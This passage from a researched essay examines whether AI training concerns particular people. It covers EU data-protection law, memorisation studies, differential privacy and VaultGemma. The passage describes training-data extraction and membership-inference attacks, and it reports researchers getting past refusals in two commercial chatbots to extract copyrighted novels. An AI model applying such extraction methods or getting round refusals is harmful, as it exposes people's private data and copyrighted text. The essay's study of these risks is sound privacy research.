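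The member states dropped Article 88c from a compromise text in April 2026, but by September a leaked proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the Council's talks, had brought it back in a different form. The new Article 88bis again named legitimate interest as a legal ground for processing personal data for AI. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by European education unions, urged governments to reject it, saying it would let technology companies use data about students and teachers. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies.

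The governments adopted the idea anyway in their position of 21 October. KIberblick points out that the idea is less new than it sounds, because developers already rely on legitimate interests. Lawyers dispute whether they may, and the proposed article would end much of that dispute. Critics call it a blanket permission, and noyb says it would create "massive loopholes" for AI.

Article 88bis may not be a blanket permission, because it refers to the GDPR's ordinary provision on legitimate interests, which includes the balancing test. A court could still find that someone's interests outweigh a company's. But a judge might also read a special article for AI as a sign that the company should normally win. The Cologne court reasoned similarly from a much vaguer signal in the AI Act, giving Meta's interest extra weight because lawmakers wanted Europe to lead in AI. The critics' worry is therefore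 reasonable even if the wording keeps the test.

The article may still change. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported in early October that the political groups in the European Parliament disagreed widely.

### Does weighing interests concede the point?

A defender of the claim could argue that the GDPR defines personal data so broadly that the balancing test is a formality, which a company must go through even when nobody has anything real at stake. If so, a court weighs Harrow's interests because the definition is broad, and that is little evidence that she has anything real at stake.

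The Cologne court's findings don't fit the claim that training targets nobody, though the claim may be true in some cases. The court called the effect on users considerable, citing reasons such as the risk of memorisation and the difficulty of deletion. Meta also gave each user a right to object to the use of their own posts, whereas people can't normally withdraw from a census, partly because the total is supposed to include everyone.

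The Council of Europe argued in 1997 that statistics need no balancing. That argument would help developers more, but neither the Cologne court nor the EDPB takes that view of training. Both consider how much training affects people and whether the developer's reasons are good enough to justify it.

The developer's aim can affect the answer. A company that builds no profiles and looks for nobody has a better case than one that does, and in Cologne this also postponed the ban on sensitive data. But Harrow can lose a balancing test and still be concerned, just as a homeowner can lose a dispute over a planned road past her house and still be affected by it. If noyb is right that companies would nearly always win under Article 88bis, lawmakers would have decided in advance that developers' interests outweigh hers, which they would need to do only if she had interests at stake.

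## How much do models retain about particular people?

The Cologne court counted the risk that a model might memorise personal data against Meta, but did not try to measure it. Developers tend to play the risk down. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on", and compared ChatGPT to a teacher who has studied widely and can explain ideas without reciting the books. This is the claim about product, that the finished model holds patterns and no information about particular people. Outsiders can test a model's contents, unlike a developer's intentions.

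### Three tests, applied to one person

A model memorises a training example when it retains something specific to that example. A correct completion doesn't prove memorisation. If a model completes "On the epilepsy forum, Ines Harrow described her" with "seizures", it may only have learned what people on epilepsy forums usually describe.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, deals with this problem by comparing training with the example and training without it:

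memorisation of example *i* = Pr(correct on *i* after training on all the data) − Pr(correct on *i* after training on everything except *i*)

The probabilities reflect random choices in training. Suppose a model trained with Harrow's post correctly gives her age at her first seizure 90% of the time, and a model trained without it does so 5% of the time. The difference is 0.85. Feldman treats an example as memorised when the difference is above a fixed level, such as 0.5. He wrote the definition for labels, such as the word "bird" attached to a picture, but the same comparison makes sense for text.

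Nobody retrains a large model to check one forum post, so researchers mostly rely on extraction, which means getting training data out of a model through its outputs. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, describe the standard test. Researchers take 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Because a model's output is partly random, Cooper and colleagues instead calculate how likely that continuation is:

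*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Each factor is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Even at 90% per token, *p* is only about 0.5%. A passage counts as extracted if *p* is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A model almost never predicts 50 tokens that well unless it has memorised them, so extraction is strong evidence that the passage is stored in the weights.

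A failure is much weaker evidence, because a different prompt might have worked. The test also works better for long passages than for short facts. The most sensitive fact about Harrow, for example, is a single word, "epilepsy", which a model could produce by luck.

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. It usually relies on models being more confident about texts they have trained on. If it succeeded, Harrow would learn that the developer used her post, which she might well want to know. A stranger would learn less, because an attacker normally needs the text already. But some datasets are revealing in themselves. For example, someone who could show that Harrow's record was in a dataset from an epilepsy clinic would learn her diagnosis.

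### Why an accurate model may have to memorise

Feldman argued that some memorisation is unavoidable in the most accurate models, so better training may not remove it entirely.

Pictures labelled "bird" include many species, seen from many angles. A few of these subgroups are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. In a dataset of *n* pictures, some subgroups will appear exactly once. Memorising that one picture helps if its subgroup makes up roughly 1/*n* of all bird pictures, because the model will probably encounter the subgroup again. It is useless if the picture is an outlier that will never recur. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the model has to memorise both kinds of picture or risk losing the useful one.

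Feldman's theorem gives the cost of refusing:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples that the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average future frequency of a kind of case that appeared once in the data. Feldman calculates this for 50,000 kinds of case and *n* = 50,000 examples, where the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. Each one-off example that the model fails to fit then adds at least 0.47/*n* to its error rate, or about one extra mistake in every 100,000 future cases. About 17% of the examples are one-offs. With ten equally common labels, a learner that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner's, which is about 15%.

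The argument depends on several assumptions:

- the learner doesn't know in advance how common each subgroup is, and enough of the data lies in subgroups with a frequency near 1/*n*;
- it can't work out the label of a rare case from the other cases;
- getting one example right helps with other members of the same subgroup;
- the labels are mostly correct.

If every subgroup had thousands of examples, a model would lose almost no accuracy by not memorising. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such theoretical settings carry over to more typical datasets.

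In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on pictures. They trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of a dataset, so they could compare models trained with and without each picture. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing those pictures lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random pictures.

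Feldman and Zhang also looked for single training pictures that made a particular test picture easier to recognise. In CIFAR-100, a smaller collection, 888 test pictures depended heavily on at least one memorised example, and 774 of these on only one. When the researchers removed the influential examples, accuracy fell from 72% to 45% on the affected test pictures, but only from 76.1% to 73.5% overall. Memorising a rare picture therefore mainly helped the model recognise the few others that resembled it, as the theory predicts. The strongest effects nearly always came from near-duplicates or photos taken together, which makes the result somewhat less impressive. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and these were mostly between similar-looking pictures from different sets.

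This is a problem for the idea that a general model learns only what many people's data have in common. Suppose that music sets off Harrow's seizures, and only her post in the data describes this. If Feldman's assumptions hold for text, the most accurate model will retain that information, and people with the same rare condition will benefit. Feldman and Zhang point out that limits on memorisation most harm groups with few examples.

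However, the model can learn that music can trigger seizures without her name. Feldman's argument shows that single examples matter, but it doesn't show that identities do. The argument applies more directly to biographical facts. Nobody can work out one scientist's birthplace from other scientists' birthplaces, so a model that is supposed to provide it has to memorise it. Developers want models to memorise such facts about public figures, and the training formula rewards predicting the same kind of fact about Harrow.

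### From GPT-2 to whole books

Extracting training data from language models became a serious research topic with work by Carlini and colleagues in 2021. According to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026), that work showed that models like OpenAI's GPT-2 memorise specific training examples, including personal information, and that memorisation can rise with model size and with how often the text appears in the data. Carlini and colleagues' 2023 follow-up added a third factor, the length of the prompt. A model is more likely to continue a passage correctly when given more of it to start from.

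These models simply continue a text. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues showed that a deployed chatbot had the same problem. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple, repetitive prompts were enough to make earlier versions of ChatGPT output training data word for word.

The most striking results since then are about books. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books from a dataset that several developers are known to have used. They calculated the extraction probability at ten-character intervals through each book. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter novel, it reproduced the whole book almost perfectly.

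Ahmed and colleagues then tried four commercial systems in August and September 2025, all of them since overtaken by newer models. They measured how much of the first Harry Potter novel came out in long, nearly exact passages:

| System | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get around refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
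| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between systems, so the table doesn't rank them by risk. Most of the team's attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

These results show that it is false to say that models in general keep no copies of anything. If a model can output a novel almost word for word, its weights must contain the information needed to reconstruct the novel. OpenAI may have meant that a model contains no files you could open and read, which is true.

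The book studies show that training can store long, specific passages, but they are a poor guide to how often it stores a private person's writing. Repetition is one of the main reasons models memorize a text, and people have copied, quoted and discussed Harry Potter all over the internet, while Harrow's post may appear only once.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-J-6B, an older open model whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers gave it 5,000 prompts that named nobody. Across three runs, the replies contained an average of 374 different email addresses that appear in the Enron emails. Checking the addresses against the training data matters because a model that has learned what email addresses look like can also invent them.

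Subramani and colleagues searched the Pile, a public training dataset, and found 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). They then gave Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly. The rate was almost 20% for email addresses, 14% for IP addresses and 3 to 5% for phone numbers. Even a model with 160 million weights reproduced 2.7%.

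These figures may overstate how much models remember. If a prompt mentions Ines Harrow and her employer, a model can guess that her email address is ines.harrow at the employer's domain without having retained it. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each item the prompt already revealed. They tested models of up to 13 billion weights, all with public training data, in 32 languages.

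Luo and colleagues' largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The overlap with the prompt averaged 90% for the addresses it got right and 50% for the ones it got wrong. When the team counted only cases with little overlap, almost no successes remained in any language. For many of the reproduced phone numbers, the prompt contained a nearly identical number, such as a fax line. The team concluded that earlier work had seriously overestimated the leakage of personal data.

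This is a strong objection to the figures from Subramani and colleagues, who did not control for such clues. Even an IP address, which nobody can guess from a name, might also appear on the previous line of a server log. But if Harrow's address contains her name, Luo and colleagues' stricter count would leave it out even if a model had memorised it. They call low overlap a necessary condition for a valid test of memorisation. Requiring it does prevent false alarms, but doesn't establish that the excluded addresses were all guesses. The two teams also used different models and data, so the gap between 20% and 1% for email addresses probably has more than one cause.

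### Facts about well-known and lesser-known people

Contact details are easy to search for, but Harrow has more reason to worry about facts such as her illness. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) measured how firmly open models associate facts with names. He took 200 people from Wikidata, a public database of facts, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. For each person, he tested five properties, such as occupation and place of birth, by checking whether a model assigned a higher probability to the true answer than to 100 false ones. To remove lucky guesses, he subtracted what the model would predict for an unspecified person and for people with similar names.

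Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the lesser-known ones on a strict measure that looked for the same fact across many wordings. When one successful wording was enough, the rate for well-known people rose above 80% for every property. The looser measure seems more relevant to privacy, since someone looking for information about Harrow can ask in several ways. But even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, and Harrow presumably does not have one.

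Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, used newer models and a wider range of people. They asked 36 models an open question about each of 4,685 people, projects and other named things. The question gave some context, such as a person's job and field. Another model then judged whether the answer contained a specific, correct fact that nobody could have guessed from the question. The average share of models that passed was:

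- 40% for working researchers;
- 12% for gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- 9% for people on the long author list of OpenAI's report on GPT-5;
- no more than 2% for invented people.

Nearly every model recognised winners of the Nobel Prize and similar awards, who ranked highest. But Li and Shi conclude that models recognise people mainly through named works, such as a widely used method or tool, and that medals and titles have little effect.

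These results are the best evidence for the developers' claim as applied to private people. Most models cannot identify a mathematical prodigy whose name is in official records and news stories, so they are probably even less able to identify a woman who once posted on a health forum.

But the study also found that, for 258 news events, recognition depended more on how intense the attention was at its peak than on how long it lasted. If the same is true of people, sudden attention should worry a private person. A week of viral posts about Harrow's seizure on a train could affect recognition more than years of quiet writing on the forum.

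A model may also hold information about a person even when it fails to answer. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 named 8% of the unfamiliar online authors it was tested on when reasoning at maximum effort, and none at lower effort. The paper suggests that longer reasoning can recover weakly memorised data.

The one study of ordinary people, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), measures how accurately models predict people's features. In interim results from 458 participants, OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted 11 of 50 features with at least 60% accuracy for everyday people. Some of this may be recall, but a model can often guess a feature such as gender from a first name, so the figure doesn't measure how much GPT-4o retained about them.

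### Can anyone tell that a post was used?

Membership inference has proved much harder than extracting famous books. The strongest attacks compare the tested model with many similar models, some trained with the record in question and some without. This takes a great deal of computation for language models, so it was unclear whether weak results came from weak attacks or from the models themselves.

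In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, on samples drawn from as many as 100 million texts. They scored the attack by the probability that it ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. When they trained the models in the usual way, with one pass over the data, the score stayed below 0.7 at every size and was about 0.55 for the largest model.

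Repetition clearly raised the score, from 0.62 to 0.74, when Hayes and colleagues trained a small model on half as much data but went through it twice. They also found that texts used late in training were generally easier to detect.

A developer can reasonably cite this as evidence that one post usually has only a slight effect on the model. A stranger who ran the attack on Harrow's post would often get the wrong answer about whether the model had trained on it. But the score is an average over all texts, and today's leading models are far larger than the ones in the experiment. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could detect a text and how easily they could extract it, so the model might still reproduce the post even if membership inference fails on it.

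### How much could fit?

In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a model's weights can hold. They trained models on data with no general patterns, so anything the models learned had to be memorised. Memorisation stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per weight, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Models trained on ordinary data memorised until this capacity was full. As the dataset grew further, they began to generalise and retained less about specific examples.

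Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can hold 252 billion bits, or about 0.017 bits per training token. Harrow's 200-token post would get an average share of about 3.4 bits, which is enough to pick one of about ten options but far too little to store her story. A developer can fairly conclude that the model can't contain its training data and has to rely on patterns that many texts share.

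But the same 252 billion bits could also hold 126 million biographies of 2,000 bits each, or around 300 words each if well-compressed English takes about one bit per character. A critic can therefore say that the model has room for a page about every resident of a large country, and that the tiny average doesn't show how much it retains about any one of them.

Both calculations are correct, but one uses an average and the other a ceiling, so neither shows what a real model keeps. Training doesn't divide capacity equally between tokens. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, used far more than an average share on Harry Potter. A useful model also can't devote all its capacity to biographies, because it needs some for grammar, programming, chemistry and much else.

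The figure of 3.6 bits is uncertain too. Morris and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion weights, so applying their result to 70 billion means extrapolating almost fifty-fold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured stored facts, such as the capital of a country, and arrived at 2 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found only about 0.8. For the same imaginary model, the estimates give:

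| Estimate | Bits per weight | Total bits | Bits per training token | Biographies that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 252 billion | 0.017 | 126 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 140 billion | 0.009 | 70 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 56 billion | 0.004 | 28 million |

Even the lowest estimate leaves room for millions of people, so limited capacity alone won't protect Harrow. But a model rarely learns a fact well from one mention, which probably does protect her. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes over the data. Developers commonly make only one pass, so a fact usually appears that often in training only if many pages repeat it.

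### What the safeguards leave behind

Because repetition matters so much, removing duplicates is an obvious remedy, and Staufer notes that earlier research found it significantly reduces memorisation. It works best on exact copies. If forty websites tell Harrow's story in their own words, software that looks for identical passages will keep all forty, and her name will appear next to "epilepsy" forty times in the training data. Larger models are also more likely to reproduce a passage in different words, which a test for exact matches misses. Removing duplicates has no effect on rare cases that appear only once, and Feldman argues that memorising them helps make a model accurate.

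Filters for personal data are good at finding strings with a fixed format, though less good than one might expect. Subramani and colleagues built a detector that improved on the best comparable tool. It flagged about 1.28 million strings in the Pile as American or Canadian phone numbers, but they estimated from a hand-checked sample that only about 278,000 were real. One source of error is the number 2147483647, which looks like a Dallas phone number but is common in code because it is the largest value a common type of integer can hold. The detector was much better at email addresses, where about three-quarters of the matches were real.

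The team did not measure how many real items the detector missed. The detector also cannot use format to tell the sentence "I was nineteen when I had my first seizure" from a line in a novel, so Harrow's friends might still recognise her from a post with her name masked.

Developers also train models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI says it does this for requests for private or sensitive information about people. This matters in ordinary use, because most users will accept a refusal. But the training changes what a model tends to output, and doesn't necessarily remove anything from the weights. Staufer compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. The further training made recall of facts about people more consistent for every property except sex or gender, where it dropped almost to zero. He suspects that developers added a safety constraint for that property.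 Ahmed and colleagues got around refusals in both systems that refused at first. However, GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter, and they recovered only part of that chapter.

Filters on a model's answers also leave the weights unchanged, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them.

Researchers are also trying to remove information from trained models, which is called unlearning. Staufer points out that people can often recover the supposedly removed information, and that the methods need a list of what to remove. To make such a list for Harrow, someone would first have to find out what the model has retained about her. The available tests can confirm that a model has retained a fact much more easily than they can show that it hasn't.

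## Can training be made to depend on no one in particular?

Because tests can't rule out that a finished model has retained something about Ines Harrow, researchers have also looked for ways to limit, before training starts, how much any one record can affect the result. The main standard is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed in 2006. It requires that a computation be nearly as likely to produce the same result without any one person's data, and it is the most exact definition available of what it would mean for a computation not to concern that person.

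*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) describes differential privacy as a promise to people that they "will not be affected, adversely or otherwise" by letting a study use their data.

### With and without one record

Take two datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that one of them also contains Harrow's post. A training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

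Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The symbols mean the following:

- **A** is the whole training procedure. It makes random choices, so the same data can produce different models, and the probabilities refer to those choices.
- **S** is any group of results someone might care about, such as all the models that complete "Ines Harrow has" with "epilepsy".
- **ε** (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how much likelier one record can make a result. The number e is about 2.718, and a smaller ε gives more protection.
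- **δ** (delta) is a small allowance for results that exceed this limit. Researchers often set it at roughly one divided by the number of records.

The limit has to hold for every possible record, so a developer doesn't need to know which posts are sensitive. This is a big advantage over filters, which have to detect a diagnosis before they can remove it.

Setting both ε and δ to zero would make each record irrelevant, but then the model couldn't learn anything from the data. If removing one record never changed the probability of getting any particular model, a developer could remove every record, one by one, and the probabilities would still be the same with an empty dataset. A useful model therefore has to depend at least slightly on individual records.

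### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified version of the ordinary training step. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. The program picks a random batch of examples.
2. For each example separately, it calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Together these slopes form the example's gradient, which has a direction and a length.
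3. It shortens ("clips") any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit.
4. It averages the clipped gradients, adds random noise, and uses the result to adjust the weights.

Suppose the limit is 1 and Harrow's post has a gradient of length 5, because the model gave her words a low probability. The program divides her gradient by 5, so her post can't affect the weights more than the limit allows for any post. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether her post was in the batch. But if thousands of posts describe seizures in similar ways, their gradients point in similar directions and together outweigh the noise. The model can learn how people write about seizures without learning much from any one of them.

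Every training step adds some privacy loss, because it gives her post another chance to influence the weights. The developer adds up this loss over the whole run to get the final ε.

### What ε = 2 allows

If a developer trains with ε = 2, and we ignore δ, adding one record can make any result at most about 7.4 (e²) times as likely. If a model trained without Harrow's post had a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing her name with "epilepsy", the chance with her post would be at most about 7.4 in 1,000.

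The same number limits membership inference. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the training data did or did not contain Harrow's post. After studying the model, the observer can reach odds of at most 7.4 to 1 that it did, a probability of 7.4/8.4, or 88%. That limit is fairly high, and "nearly as likely" understates a factor of 7.4. Dwork calls the choice of ε "a social question", because the mathematics doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

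Suppose Harrow wrote ten posts, and the guarantee protects each one separately. Removing one post can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e², so the limit for removing all ten is (e²)¹⁰ = e²⁰, or about 485 million.

| Records about one person | ε for the person | Largest ratio | Observer's highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 98% |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 99.9999% |
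| 10 | 20 | 485 million | 99.9999998% |

With ten posts, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, though the model may not reveal them. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, note that DP-SGD has tighter limits than this simple multiplication gives, and real leakage is often lower still. According to McKenna and colleagues, even ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, can make training data harder to reconstruct. But Harrow would then be relying on experiments again, rather than on the proof that differential privacy was meant to provide.

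### One post or one person?

A guarantee is about people only if its unit, the thing D has and D′ lacks, is a person. If the unit is a document or a sequence (a fixed-length stretch of text), the guarantee protects people who wrote a lot much less than people who wrote little.

The Enron emails show how large the difference can be. In the version Chua and colleagues used for training, half the senders had no more than two records, but the average was 13.2 and one sender had 5,049. A guarantee of ε = 2 per record would give little protection to a sender with the average number of records and none to the one with 5,049.

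Developers can protect people equally if they know who wrote what. They can cap the number of records per person and add enough noise to hide that many, or they can average each person's gradients and clip the average, so that a person with 5,049 emails has no more influence than a person with one. Chua and colleagues tried both methods on a small version of GPT-2, and the protection made its predictions worse. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, rose from about 20 without privacy to about 28 at ε = 8 and 34 at the stricter ε = 1.

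Emails have a sender, but text from the web is harder to link to one person. A crawler may collect posts under Harrow's own name from Harrow's forum, posts under her nickname from another site, and strangers' quotations of her from a third.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, trained with differential privacy from the start. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (about one in nine billion) for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

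Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in their *VaultGemma* announcement that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally supply it. This sensibly separates Harrow from the German chancellor, whose name is in a vast number of sequences, without a list of public figures. But the protection depends on how many sequences contain a fact, so if forty websites repeat Harrow's story, the guarantee protects her little more than it protects the chancellor.

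Even a single post may get less protection than ε = 2. Google copied some documents into the training mixture up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. If Harrow's post went in seven times, the simple limit for it would be ε = 14, or a ratio of 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that where a developer can tell whose data is whose, protecting users would be better than protecting sequences.

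Still, the method worked well in tests. Google ran the standard extraction test on about a million training samples, counting nearly exact continuations as well as exact ones. It detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, but detected some in every Gemma model trained without it.

This comparison matters for the claim about aim because it shows that a developer's lack of interest in individuals doesn't limit what a model learns from them. Google trained VaultGemma on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models and presumably wasn't looking for Harrow in either case, yet the Gemma 2 models memorised some of their training data. VaultGemma is smaller, which may explain part of the difference, but its guarantee comes from the clipping and the noise.

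The price was a large loss of ability. The scores below are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights, no privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easier school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

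Google estimated that private training was about five years behind ordinary training. The gap is widest on trivia, as expected if the noise added during private training mainly hides facts that few texts mention.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles about scientific topics and checked each factual statement against Wikipedia. About 40% of VaultGemma's statements matched Wikipedia, compared with 50% for the similar-sized Gemma 3. GPT-2 did as well as VaultGemma, although Wikipedia's articles on these topics did not exist when OpenAI trained it. VaultGemma made more things up instead of just leaving out what it hadn't learned, so a private model that knows nothing about Harrow might still invent an illness for her.

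### Can larger models be private?

McKenna and colleagues studied how training with differential privacy scales, using models with up to 778 million weights. They found that, for a fixed amount of computing, the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. For 10²² arithmetic operations, they estimated that the best model would have about 100 million weights with differential privacy and 10 billion without. Beyond a certain point, more computing hardly helps unless the developer also collects data from more people or accepts a larger ε.

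They estimate that training a model of VaultGemma's size as well as possible, with ε at about 10, could take data from a billion people, or roughly one in eight people alive. At ε = 10, including one person's data can change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of about 22,000. Their calculation assumes that each person contributes only one sequence, but few regular internet users contribute so little.

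No developer appears to have released a larger language model trained privately from scratch since VaultGemma, and Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example in September 2026. Sinha's June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026), concentrated on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Private fine-tuning is much more practical than private training from scratch, and a hospital could use it to protect its patients' records. But it protects only the data used for fine-tuning. If the original model had already memorised Harrow's post, private fine-tuning would not remove it, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create "a false sense of security".

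Differential privacy is also practical for narrower products. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), Google now uses a new system to train models for its Android keyboard, and outsiders can verify the privacy guarantee. The data comes from separate devices, so a developer can tell one contributor's data from another's, whereas a web crawl isn't divided by contributor.

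### Mary's insurance premium

A study can satisfy differential privacy and still affect people. Dwork gives the example of an invented smoker, Mary, whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen even if she had not taken part, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without her. Dwork therefore attributes the harm to the finding and not to Mary's participation. The finding also helps Mary, who joins a programme to stop smoking.

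This gives developers a precise version of their claim. If they trained a model with a small ε per person, they could tell Harrow that the model would probably have done almost all the same things without her data. The claim about product would then be very nearly true, and this assurance would be much stronger than saying they weren't looking for her.

Differential privacy would not make the claim about use true. An employer who pasted Harrow's emails into a private model could still get a correct guess about her health, and leaving her post out of the training data would have made almost no difference to that guess. Differential privacy was never meant to prevent such guesses, and whether she has a moral complaint about one is a separate question.

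The guarantee also covers only what the computation releases. A developer that trains privately has copied Harrow's post and may have kept it, so European law would still treat the post as personal data.

### Secrets that other people write down

A harder problem is that people write about each other. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) imagine that Alice texts her friend Bob about her divorce, and Bob mentions it to Charlie. If a developer removes everything Alice wrote, Bob's message to Charlie still reveals the divorce. A guarantee that treats each writer as a unit would therefore ensure only that the model hardly depends on Alice's own words.

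Such a guarantee sometimes also protects someone who is only written about. Brown and colleagues found an Enron employee's email that contained his wife's social security number. She wrote none of the Enron emails, but if only her husband's emails contained the number, limiting his influence on the model would also limit how much it could learn about the number. The same applies to Harrow if only her neighbour ever mentions her epilepsy online.

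The protection weakens as more people repeat the information, but information that many people have written can still be sensitive. Brown and colleagues point out that people often share sensitive information widely within a group. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for a year before they published anything. A support forum may have hundreds of members who know about Harrow's seizures and would never tell her employer.

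Differential privacy also misses a difference between Harrow and Mary, because it measures how much a result depends on a record, not whom the result describes. The study of smoking would reach the same conclusion without Mary's record because the conclusion is about smokers in general. A model could learn Harrow's diagnosis even if any one of the forty websites that repeat it were left out, but the diagnosis is still about her.

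A developer could try to close this gap by making the unit all the text about a person, whoever wrote it. Brown and colleagues consider a similar unit, a piece of private information such as Alice's divorce. They object that someone would first have to work out where each secret begins and ends, which differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary. A unit for each person would have the same difficulty, and many texts would belong to several people at once. Such a unit would also stop the model from learning much about the German chancellor, unless the developer made an exception for public figures. To find all the text about Harrow, the developer would have to search its data for her and link the results to her identity, which OpenAI says it does not do.

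## Is a trained model itself information about people?

General models retain some facts about some people. Training them with differential privacy could limit this, but it still reduces their ability too much. Whether the weights are therefore personal data is a legal question. If they are, every company that keeps a copy of a model needs a legal ground for it, and Ines Harrow could ask the company what the model holds about her and demand that it correct or erase it. If they are not, the GDPR still covers the training data, what people type into the model and what it returns, but a company could store and sell the model like any other software.

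### The Hamburg paper

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) defended the claim about product in detail on legal grounds. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* argues that a language model stores no personal data.

The authority's argument starts with tokens, the fragments into which software cuts text before training. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these is about anybody. The weights then capture how fragments tend to follow each other. "Ller" often comes after "Mü", but so does "he", which makes "Mühe", the German word for effort. The authority considers these patterns facts about German, not about Mia Müller.

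The authority then compared tokens and weights with things that the Court of Justice of the EU had treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. All of these point to a particular person or to something that belongs to them. The authority concluded that tokens and weights lack this "direct, targeted association to individuals". It also cited Denmark's regulator, which had compared a model to a statistical report. The conclusions in such a report are not personal data, even though a statistician needed personal data to reach them.

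The authority knew that researchers had extracted personal details from models. It replied that a model can produce a true statement by coincidence, and that EU law counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. An extraction attack takes expertise, and the attacker needs the training data to check the results. Getting around a developer's safeguards might be a crime in Germany.

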